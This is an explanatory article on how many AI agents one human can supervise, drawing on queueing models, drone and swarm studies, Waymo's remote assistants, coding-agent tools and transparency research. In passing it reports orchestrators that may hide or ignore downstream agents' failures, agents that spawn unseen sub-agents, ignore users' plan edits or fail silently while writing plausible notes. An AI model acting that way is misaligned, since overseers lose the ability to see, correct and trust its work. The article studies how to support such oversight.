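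fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

At the network desk, with three-minute interactions and two minutes of waiting, the formula gives three agents, half the original estimate.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with some flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a timed bombing mission. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays: a table of the schedule, a colour-coded timeline, a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes, or a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

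Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, waits during interactions 82 seconds, and waits because the operator had lost track 264 seconds. This last kind made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Even with the largely automatic drones, the estimate fell by 36%.

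The display that highlighted busy periods did surprisingly badly. Its users fixated on smoothing out the schedule, followed recommendations that sometimes created new conflicts, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. With only three people per display, the comparison between displays is weak. Cummings and Mitchell also recorded lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the person was doing nothing else, so someone thinking about that drone may have counted as unaware. But the waits attributed to lost awareness were so much longer than the waits in the queue that this probably doesn't change which was longer. An interface that only shortens the queue therefore leaves most of the delay.

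### When requests arrive at random

Agents sometimes have to wait even if the operator notices every request immediately, because requests bunch up. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, usually explained with one mechanic who looks after several machines that break down at random. In this model, the lengths of working periods and interactions follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones.

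With six agents, ten-minute working periods and two-minute interactions, the operator is busy only about 81% of the time, but agents still queue. An agent that needs help waits about 2.8 minutes on average before the operator turns to it, and only 28% of requests get attention immediately. On average, four of the six agents are working. The table gives the same calculation for fewer agents, and for interactions that take three minutes because the operator has to regain the context.

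| Agents | Busy (2-minute interactions) | Average wait | Busy (3-minute interactions) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 62% | 1.6 min |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 76% | 2.8 min |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 86% | 4.4 min |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 93% | 6.4 min |

Earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator at the network desk should supervise four agents if interactions take two minutes, or three agents if they take three minutes. Each further agent contributes less. With three-minute interactions, the sixth adds only about a fifth of a working agent, because it mostly makes the others wait longer for the operator.

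All of this assumes that agents run into trouble independently. In the model with two-minute interactions, all six agents need the operator at once less than 1% of the time. But during the outage, one broken link could stop several agents in the same minute. If all six ask for help together and each interaction takes two minutes, the last agent waits 10 minutes and the average wait is 5 minutes. With the extra minute for context, the last agent waits 15 minutes and the average wait is 7.5 minutes.

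An outage probably also makes decisions harder and slower, and shortens the time an agent can safely run unattended (its neglect time). If neglect time fell to five minutes and each decision took five, fan-out would be two. A team that had set its number of agents for an average night would then be running three times as many as its operator could supervise.

### Commanding a swarm

In the simulator experiments that Cummings and Mitchell list, one person controlled between one and twelve aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did by themselves. One person supervised far more robots in a field exercise reported by Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

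The exercise took place at a US Army training site in November 2021, as part of OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A commander in a virtual reality headset sent drones and ground vehicles through a mock town to find and respond to markers that stood for hazards, people and pieces of intelligence. The swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles, and shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours.

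No commander could attend to a hundred vehicles one by one, so the commander ordered a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Drones swapped places automatically when their batteries ran low. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. The commander mostly supervised groups and plans, which were far fewer than the vehicles. The closest equivalent at the network desk is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents. It brings its own problems, because the parts depend on each other.

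Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour out of nearly 17 hours. The estimates are less precise than these figures suggest, because the researchers had built their workload estimator for a different task. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so visual workload came from a model. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years.

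The commanders also had plenty of help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm team in the same programme that divided its people into five roles. The swarm operator turns the mission plan into tactics and can ask a "swarm health engineer" to investigate errors or command individual vehicles. The exercise therefore shows that one trained person can give the orders for a large swarm when other people deal with individual vehicles that go wrong, but an operator working alone on a night shift doesn't have that help.

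Another DARPA competition, which sent robots underground, allowed each team only one human supervisor once the robots had entered. The team described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) had designed its robots to need very little human help. In its first field deployment, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object, so the team added ways for the supervisor to intervene. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but the team reports that small changes to the interface then reduced it drastically.

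### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

The largest ratio in everyday use comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* compares this with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The true ratio is probably lower, since some vehicles are off the road at any given time. On the other hand, the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the police.

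According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars in ambiguous situations instead of watching vehicles for trouble. Advice arrives within seconds on average. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, can reject the advice, and usually resolves the question by itself. A spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) said assistants mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the car.

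These features make interactions short and keep the car working while it waits. They also let any free assistant answer any car, since an assistant can deal with a blocked lane without knowing the rest of the journey. Sharing a queue cuts waiting. If two operators with six agents each shared all twelve instead, the average wait in the earlier model would fall from 2.8 minutes to about 2. But if sharing added a minute to every interaction because neither operator knew the other's agents, the wait would rise to about 5.5 minutes.

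An assistant's workload depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes, as well as on the number of cars per assistant. Waymo had not disclosed how often its cars ask for help when Futurism reported the figures, so nobody outside the company could calculate the workload. If a question took 30 seconds, each car would have to run for an average of 21 minutes between questions for one assistant to keep up with 43 of them. Lawmakers have mostly asked who the assistants are and where they work. Senator Ed Markey sent similar letters to Tesla, Zoox and Aurora, and a congressman asked the transportation department to investigate Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines.

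### Failures that look like progress

Applying the formula to language-model agents requires knowing their neglect time. The comparison with robots is weakest here, because a simple robot visibly stops at a rock, while a language-model agent that has misunderstood a fault keeps running tests and writing plausible notes about them. Olsen and Goodrich met a mild form of this problem. A robot driving into a dead end may be getting closer to its target very fast, so its measured effectiveness is high although it is making negative progress. Their users often saw the dead end on a map before the robot detected it, but an operator supervising a language-model agent has to find it in the text of a trace.

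An interface can easily record how long an agent runs before it asks for help, but this overestimates neglect time if the agent sometimes goes wrong without asking. If the agents at the network desk ask for help every ten minutes but their work typically stops being acceptable after six, fan-out with two-minute interactions is four agents, not the six that the recorded time implies. The operator can also only find out which agents have gone wrong by checking ones that seem fine, and the formula would have to count that time as interaction.

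Trust also affects measured neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot interrupt it sooner, so its measured neglect time falls even though the robot hasn't changed. A team that measures neglect time by watching operators who trust their agents too much will get a figure that is too high, and may assign those operators more agents as a result.

Interaction time is a problem too, because agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that one user task leads its Claude model to take about 12 actions and write about 3,200 words, which would take an average adult more than 13 minutes to read. If each agent at the network desk wrote that much every ten minutes, an operator who read every word couldn't keep up with even one. Anyone who supervises six therefore relies on summaries, tests and selective reading.

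In one respect, AI agents are easier to supervise than drones, because many can stop and wait for an answer without harm, whereas a drone that waits over a threat area may be lost. A coding agent with an unanswered question only loses time. But an agent that stops halfway through a router repair may leave a town offline until somebody answers.

### Developers with several coding agents

Most of what is known about people supervising several language-model agents comes from programming. Of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, eight typically ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who sent small, self-contained problems to as many as 20 sessions in the cloud. They generally started a second session because they were waiting for the first. The queue calculation also gave three for an operator who needs three minutes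 per interaction, though that may be a coincidence.

The developers' complaints match the waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured. Developers most reliably missed the signals that needed the fastest response, which were errors and requests for clarification. They would come back to a window and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. One called this "wasting my agent's time". Another returned to a session and "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions they had given it. Seven of the 14 kept written logs of decisions and results, partly so that they could pick up a session again. Overlapping tasks also created extra work, and one developer found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

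Long and colleagues then tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Before work starts, the tool suggests which tasks can run side by side. While the agents run, it keeps a summary of each session, and its dashboard marks waiting agents with a blinking yellow card. Each developer had 20 minutes for six small tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six others with ordinary coding tools. Half used ParallelPilot first.

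| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |

Output per minute rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred the tool to their usual setup. Participants could follow more agents, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them.

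Participants in the study also didn't have to review code or merge the agents' changes in either condition, so the 63% figure leaves out what is probably the longest interaction in real work. If each result takes ten minutes to review, an agent that finishes sooner only joins the review queue sooner. The tool combined planning, logging and alerts, and the comparison can't show which of them helped. A workplace test that included review and counted errors would give much better evidence of how many agents a developer can supervise.

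### Choosing which agent comes next

Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to direct an operator's attention. The interface can show each robot in turn, so the operator doesn't have to choose but may reach an urgent case too late. It can show a summary of all the robots and let the operator choose, though choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows. Or it can calculate which robot needs attention most and show that one first.

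The third method, a ranked attention queue, suits the outage best. Suppose agent 1 asks at 02:10 whether to group some duplicate alarms, four other routine questions follow, and agent 5 then asks for approval of a detour that would put 20,000 customers back online. If the operator answers in order of arrival and spends two minutes on each question, agent 5 waits ten minutes. If the operator answers agent 5 first, it doesn't wait, and each routine question waits two minutes longer. The average wait is the same, but now only the routine questions wait, which does little harm.

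A ranking is useful only if it measures need well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. An interface that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep sending the user back to it, although abandoning it might be best. If security cameras are ranked by movement, the guard will see waving trees throughout a windstorm. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a bad measure may work worse than showing each robot in turn. The user may also take longer to regain context, because they don't know why a robot has come up. A short reason next to each item, such as "20,000 customers offline, detour ready", would help.

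The queue also contains only agents that have asked for something or set off an alarm. If Agent 4 recorded the power alarm without treating it as important, the agent won't appear in the queue. Showing each agent in turn is therefore still useful as an occasional check on agents that seem to be fine. Expected durations can also catch some silent failures. Several developers in Long and colleagues' interviews took an unexpected delay as a reason to look, for example when a deployment that should take two or three minutes was still running after ten. An interface could flag such delays automatically, but it would miss an agent working on the wrong problem at normal speed.

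Alerts should depend on what happens if nobody responds. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the display highlighted periods when the operator would be busy, and people attended to these to the detriment of the mission. At the network desk, a completed log search can be added to a list without an alert. A stalled, half-finished router change should interrupt the operator, and so should evidence against a repair awaiting approval.

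Batching questions reduces the time an operator spends regaining context. Suppose agent 4 has three questions about power at different sites, and the operator needs a minute to regain the context and a minute to answer each question. Answering them separately takes six minutes, and answering them together takes four. The first question has to wait for the third, so batching only suits questions that aren't urgent, ideally when the agent has other work to do in the meantime. Fewer interruptions might also limit approval fatigue, the decline in attention to permission prompts as they accumulate. Waymo's multiple-choice format saves time on each question because the operator doesn't have to compose an answer, but the right answer may not be among the choices.

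The remaining option is to run fewer agents. The interface can show how busy the operator is and hold back new tasks when the workload passes a limit. A reasonable starting limit is 70%. ParallelPilot takes a milder approach, giving advice at the planning stage. In Long and colleagues' illustration, a developer asks whether a fourth agent would finish the work sooner. She learns from the tool that it wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, so she stays with three. At the network desk, the limit should fall during an outage, when interactions get longer and requests arrive together. The operator might pause agents 1 and 3 after collecting their first results and concentrate on the agents whose findings conflict, if pausing them doesn't leave any network changes half-finished.

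## Working with agents that divide a task among themselves

The operator can pause agents 1 and 3 safely only if no other agent needs their results. Fan-out calculations leave out such dependencies because they treat every agent as a separate job. At the network desk, five of the six agents are working on the same outage and read one another's notes, so one agent can build on another's mistake.

Suppose agent 1 loads only the alarms from 02:00 onwards, because that is when the city went offline. It misses the power alarm from 01:58, and the error spreads.

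| Time | Agent | What it took from another agent | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | 1 (alarms) | Nothing | "No power alarms" |
| 02:09 | 2 (configuration changes) | "No power alarms" | "Power ruled out. The 01:40 routing change caused the outage." |
| 02:11 | 5 (detours) | "Power ruled out" | A detour that would put 20,000 customers back online |

Each step looks reasonable. Agent 1's note is true of the alarms it loaded, but it leaves out the cut-off time. Agent 2 treats the absence of an alarm as proof that every site has power. Agent 5 then plans a detour through the building that lost power, where the equipment may be running on batteries.

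By 02:11 the operator has three accounts that fit together, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Three agents that each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if agents 2 and 5 build on agent 1's note, all three are wrong whenever the note is, which is 20% of the time.

To resolve this, the operator needs to see what each agent is doing, who told it to do so, and which claims it took from other agents. Agent 5's detour would cause the damage, but rejecting it would leave agent 2's diagnosis unchanged. The operator can address both by correcting agent 1's note, as long as the interface shows that agents 2 and 5 relied on it. The routing change may still be the cause, but agent 2 does not yet have a good reason to rule out the power failure.

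Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Orchestration*, call such chains cascading failures and describe other ways a group of agents can confuse its user. Agents may create further agents the user doesn't know about. They may have competing goals, as when a sales agent cuts a price to close a deal and a pricing agent rejects the discount. If the user talks only to an orchestrator, it may hide or ignore failures by agents further down the chain. Schömbs and colleagues worked from existing tools and invented scenarios, so they identify possible problems without measuring how often they occur.

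### What joint work requires

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) name four requirements for joint work. The participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together and to signal if they are dropping out. They must be able to predict one another's actions and to direct one another as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

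Putting a fact on a screen doesn't make it common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called a member of his staff, because he couldn't tell whether that person had noticed it. Similarly, the power alarm at the network desk is on record, but the operator can't see whether agent 2 has read it.

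In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a design method for people and robots that depend on one another. The method concentrates on observability, predictability and directability, meaning that each participant should be able to see what matters about the others' state, anticipate what they will do, and influence it.

At the network desk, common ground could be a shared list of assumptions. Each entry would give the claim, its source, the period it covers and the agents that have used it. Agent 1's note would read "no power alarms since 02:00, used by agents 2 and 5", and agent 4's alarm from 01:58 could appear beside it. The list would be incomplete, because software can record which notes an agent opened but not which of them shaped its conclusion.

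For observability, the interface could map each agent's current task, who assigned it, and whose results it is waiting for. The operator would check this map before pausing agent 1. For predictability, the interface should also show each agent's next step and its trigger, such as "agent 5 will submit a detour when agent 2 reports a cause". Klein and colleagues warn that agents may become less predictable as designers make them more adaptable, so showing next steps matters most for the most flexible agents.

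Directability requires a control that lets a supervisor correct an assumption once and pause every agent that relied on it. Klein and colleagues also recommend policies, rules that limit what agents may do and that people can change without rewriting the software. A policy against routing traffic through a site before checking the site's power would have stopped agent 5, regardless of what agent 2 had concluded.

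Language models add their own difficulties. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list twelve problems, covering what agents must convey to users, what users must convey to agents, and communication in general. They use "common ground" in a narrow, operational sense and don't suggest that agents understand things as people do.

One of these problems is that users often can't tell what an agent can do in a particular situation. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a published dataset about leaves, and it charted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but not from the tool it used to draw the chart. Similarly, an operator may know that agent 1 reads alarms but not that tonight it has read only those since 02:00.

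Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. "Restore the city" could mean reconnecting as many customers as possible or reconnecting the hospitals first, and two agents may read it differently. The same agent may also take different steps when given the same request twice. When several agents work together, each handover is another chance for a misreading, and the operator usually isn't part of these handovers.

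### Agreeing on goals and plans

An orchestrator saves the operator from handling every handover, but it also becomes the operator's main source of information about the other agents. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a prototype designed to keep this arrangement understandable by separating goals from tasks. A goal is a state that should hold, such as having a confirmed ticket to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a sequence of actions that might achieve the goal, such as searching for flights and checking out.

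The user describes the job in ordinary language, and the orchestrator turns it into a hierarchy of goals. The screen first shows only the top level, and the user can expand it and correct the wording or the constraints before work begins. The orchestrator then matches tasks to agents by comparing what each task needs with each agent's tools and past performance. These assignments stay hidden unless the user opens them.

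As the agents work, software checks each goal against conditions that a machine can test. Hard conditions are requirements and soft ones are preferences. Zhou combines them in a score, where λ sets the weight of the preferences:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

The score can mislead by ranking a plan that breaks a hard condition above one that meets them all. Suppose a repair has four hard conditions and two soft ones, and λ is 0.5. A plan that meets every hard condition but neither soft one scores 1.0. A plan that breaks one hard condition, perhaps by cutting off another town, but meets both soft ones scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. OrchVis also reports whether each goal has been achieved, and an operator would need to check that before the score.

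Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, shows the user the steps instead. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how its orchestrator writes a numbered plan that names the agent for each step, for example a web agent to find papers and a coding agent to put them in a spreadsheet. In what they call co-planning, the user edits the steps directly or asks for changes in the chat, and work starts only after the user accepts the plan.

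This kind of plan shows clearly how the work is divided, but it doesn't show everything the agents will do. Each agent can take several actions within a step and change its approach without going back to the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more than the step described. The plans in their system also can't branch or contain parallel steps, so the operator couldn't use one to lay out five agents investigating an outage at once.

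### Sharing the work and settling conflicts

Once the user accepts a plan, Magentic-UI's orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs changing and which agent should act next. The user can pause the work at any point, take over the browser and hand it back, which Mozannar and colleagues call co-tasking. The orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, because the software represents the user as another member of the team, but it is instructed to ask for help only after the other agents have tried.

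To estimate how much such help improves accuracy, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant skills. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. They answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on their own, 42.6% when a more capable model played the user, and 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question.

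In the last case the agents asked for help on only 10% of the questions, so a little well-informed help appears to improve the results a lot. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, when the agents had produced none, so some of the improvement may come from the user answering alone. A simulated user also doesn't get tired or lose track of a session, as a person might.

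Twelve people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, all at the same time. The interface keeps each job in its own session and marks those that need the user, which Mozannar and colleagues call multi-tasking. Participants rated the system fairly easy to use, but only five of the twelve agreed that they would like to use it often. Some found it hard to resume a session, and others complained that the agents ignored changes they had made to the plan. Participants also checked the results in very different ways.

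None of the three jobs depended on another, so the study didn't test whether people notice when an error passes between jobs. Mozannar and colleagues also didn't measure productivity or compare participants with people working without the system. The study suggests that newcomers can follow several short jobs, but that is very different from supervising agents that share an investigation.

OrchVis deals more directly with dependencies. In Zhou's example, one agent books an outbound flight that clashes with an evening show another agent has planned. The interface highlights the two goals and opens a panel with the goals above and the agents' tasks and tool calls below. The user can compare suggested repairs by their predicted progress, risk and cost. Meanwhile, the orchestrator pauses only the affected branches of the plan. At the network desk, it could hold back agent 2's change and agent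 5's detour while agent 4 keeps checking sites.

Detecting the conflict is harder. Agents 1, 2 and 5 agree with one another, and only agent 4's record contradicts them. Software like OrchVis could flag that contradiction if it tested the condition "every site on the detour has power" against current readings. If nobody had thought to include that condition, the interface might show three goals progressing normally. OrchVis is evidence that someone can design such an interface, but Zhou reports no evaluation and leaves user studies to future work, so it is not yet known whether the interface helps anyone.

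### Editing a message between agents

An operator who suspects agent 1's note would like to know what the other agents would have concluded without it. Developers can run this kind of test with AGDebugger. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues built the tool after interviewing five developers who struggled to find errors in long conversations between agents (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). In the two failed runs they used for their study, the agents had exchanged 71 and 90 messages, and each log was more than 6,000 words long.

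AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message, so the user can go back to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the conversation from there. The new run appears in a column beside the original, so the user can see where the two diverge. Some states are only approximate. For a web agent, the tool restores the page address and scroll position but not everything happening inside the page.

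At the network desk, the operator could change agent 1's note to "no power alarms since 02:00, earlier alarms not checked" and rerun agent 2's analysis without letting it change the network. If agent 2 now asks agent 4 about power, its original diagnosis may have rested on the note, but one rerun proves little because language models can give different answers to the same input. If agent 2 names the routing change as the cause in nine of ten reruns with the old note and two of ten with the new one, the note probably affected the diagnosis.

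Epperson and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. First, six people looked for errors in both failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that couldn't reset messages. They described the errors equally well with either version, but five of the six preferred the full tool. Even with the full tool, they still had to find the right message to replay, and they read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit.

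Eight other people then spent 30 minutes trying to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing messages near the beginning. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Of the 24 edits made in total, 14 made an instruction more specific. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5 but were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference.

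Unlike an operator, these people knew that the run had failed, had a list of its errors, and worked while nothing was offline. The study covered two web research questions, so it provides little evidence about live operations, where time is short and some actions are irreversible. Returning to an earlier message doesn't unsend an email, for example. AGDebugger looks more useful for working out the next morning what went wrong than for deciding what to do at 02:11.

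### Dashboards for building and running teams of agents

Commercial and open-source tools for teams of agents mostly serve the developers who build those teams. Schömbs and colleagues compared several in mid-2025. LangGraph Studio shows the agents and their connections as a graph, and lets developers inspect individual steps and set points where the work stops for a human. AutoGen Studio lets developers assemble a team by dragging parts onto a canvas, set stopping conditions, and follow the conversation between agents. CrewAI Studio assigns agents to "crews", gives each task a status, and prints a running plain-text log.

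These tools provide much of what observability requires, because a developer can see which agents exist, how they connect and what they are doing. But none of the features that Schömbs and colleagues describe lists the assumptions that one agent has taken from another. A graph would show that agent 1 passes messages to agent 2, but the operator would still have to find "No power alarms" in the log and work out that a time limit was missing.

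A correction may also arrive late. If the operator tells the orchestrator that a site has lost power, agents already at work may keep following the old instruction until the message reaches them. A dashboard could show which agents have received the correction and which have changed their work because of it. Schömbs and colleagues suggest grouping agents by function, like departments in a company, to keep large teams manageable. This would simplify the screen, but a single status light for a group could hide one agent's failure.

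### Teammate or tool

Designers must also decide how an interface presents the agents. The case for presenting them as teammates starts from their dependence on people and on one another. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, want machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. Unlike a simple tool, an agent should warn others when it is about to fail. Klein and colleagues give the example of aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew. When the automation reaches its limit, the crew may take over too late or unprepared.

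Klein and colleagues were nonetheless cautious about the comparison. They thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of agreement that binds a human team, and that future agents might at best join as a young child or a novice does. They also pointed out that people predict their teammates by imagining how they themselves would think, which usually doesn't work with machines. Their paper predates language models by many years. An agent that writes like a colleague may make this mistake easier, because its notes seem to come from a humanlike mind.

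Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, has long argued for tools under human control. Zhou cites his 1997 debate with Pattie Maes about whether people should operate software directly or let agents act for them. Shneiderman objects to treating software as a partner, not to automation itself, and he holds that a system can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in control. People can predict and master a good tool, and they remain responsible for what they do with it. If a "teammate" makes a bad change, people can more easily blame the software, which can't answer for its actions.

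The prototypes give the user different roles. Magentic-UI's orchestrator can assign work to the user as it would to any other agent. Zhou rejects the idea of the human as just another agent and wants the person to set the overall direction. If an orchestrator asks the network operator to confirm the power at a site and the operator is busy, a design like Magentic-UI's should make clear whether the other agents will wait or carry on.

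There is little evidence on which presentation works better, and Schömbs and colleagues describe controlled user studies of the effects of presentation in multi-agent systems as still scarce. They cite research in which people rated information from a language model as less risky when the model referred to itself as "I". They also cite a finding that, when agents seem very human, people disclose more to those presented as servants than to those presented as mentors. Both results suggest that presentation can change how people treat the same software, but neither involves supervising work.

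The evidence on responsibility is even more limited. One participant in the Magentic-UI study described the arrangement as "I'm the pilot and it will become co-pilot", which combines partnership with a clear chain of command. This is one person's view of the role, and it doesn't show what people do when an agent makes a mistake.

An interface can meet the requirements of joint work without calling the agents teammates. A shared list of assumptions, a map of who is waiting for whom and a warning from an agent in trouble would be just as useful if the operator thought of the agents as tools. Names and characters are harder to justify. Schömbs and colleagues imagine a user who trusts Paul, a pricing strategist, with sensitive data that Piggy, a cheerful sales agent, was built to handle. A label such as "Agent 4, power and site equipment" is less appealing, but it tells the operator which agent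 to ask about the building.

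## Transparency: what the operator can see of an agent's work

Knowing which agent to ask helps only if the interface shows enough of that agent's work. Transparency is how far the interface lets the operator see an agent's goals, actions, limits and expected results. It differs from explanation, which states why an agent did or proposes something, and from verification, which checks an agent's work against evidence other than the agent's own account.

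Agent 6's router repair in the other town is transparent if a trace lists every command and the router's replies. A note that the agent replaced a route because the old one formed a loop explains the repair. But the operator still doesn't know whether the town's customers are online. They can verify that by testing a connection from outside the town, which works just as well if the trace is empty.

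An operator can see every step of an agent's work and still be unable to tell whether the result is right. Seeing the steps mainly helps the operator decide what to test, notice whether the agent has strayed from its task, and identify which part to redo if a test fails.

### Three levels of transparency

The best-known model of transparency comes from research for the US Army. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes what an agent's interface has to show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). For agent 2's proposal at the network desk, the levels might look like this.

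| Level | What the interface shows | Agent 2 at 02:09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | "Restore the city by undoing the 01:40 routing change" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The change came 20 minutes before the outage. Power ruled out." |
| 3 | The result it expects, with its uncertainty | "Traffic should return within three minutes. Some sites may take longer." |

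Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues think an interface can sometimes leave one out. They suggest that in an urgent situation, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. At 02:09, leaving out level 2 would be a mistake, because it contains the claim about power, which is the weak point in agent 2's proposal.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because an interface that reveals an agent to be unreliable should make people trust it less. They also expected the extra information to add to the operator's workload, though software could offset some of that by calculating the chances of success.

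### Experiments with simulated agents

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended a main plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning as well, and eight that also included its predictions and uncertainty. In each set of eight, the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

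Participants performed better as transparency increased, without an increase in workload or response time. This is probably because they could spot the agent's errors from the reasons it gave. Someone who knows what the commander wants can see that the agent has left it out. The agent was also wrong 37.5% of the time, which gives people more reason to stay alert than the 5% error rate in the earlier example of 200 router changes.

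Participants also trusted the agent more, although its reliability stayed the same. They accepted and rejected its plans more appropriately, so their reliance improved, but it is less clear that the added trust was justified.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews other experiments, whose results are less clear-cut. When Stowers and colleagues repeated Mercado's experiment with a slightly different interface, people again performed best with the most information, but they took significantly longer to respond. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Displaying the robot's predictions helped people understand and anticipate it, but displaying its uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, reports that displaying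 uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. Lower trust may be appropriate, though, if the agent has good reason to be uncertain.

More detail about an agent's reasons can also do harm. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy while a software agent suggested changes of route. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with a time, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the time brought complacency and performance back to roughly where they were with no reason. The reviewers suggest that people found the time ambiguous. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, reasons mostly failed to help and seemed to hurt those most prone to complacency.

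A time added to agent 1's note could be just as ambiguous. "No power alarms, 02:00" could mean that the agent checked at 02:00 or checked everything since then.

### What the experiments add up to

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military. The benefits of transparency were clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals, or supervised an agent and could step in. In three studies, transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. The effects were unclear when people only monitored the agent.

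Transparency mostly did not increase workload, despite fears that it would. Only two studies found an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, people reported more effort, mainly on a scale of physical workload, perhaps because they had more text to read. The remaining studies that measured workload found no change or a reduction. People responded to proposals faster in some studies and more slowly in others.

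The review also covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, which are probably the closest to work at a network desk. In the first two, the interface showed what the automation was doing beside the plant components it was controlling. Operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In the third, an agent ran much of the plant and separate displays showed its activities. These displays did not improve situation awareness, and operators detected fewer deviations and checked less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra displays drew their attention. Showing agents' traces on a separate screen from the network map could cause the same problem.

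Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results could depend on how researchers measured situation awareness. In one study, transparency improved scores on a direct test of awareness but not on a questionnaire in which people rated their own awareness. The questionnaire may measure people's confidence more than their knowledge. In another study, pilots checked the agent's plans less when the interface was more transparent. This saves time if the plans are right, but it means that people can come to rely on transparency instead of checking the plans.

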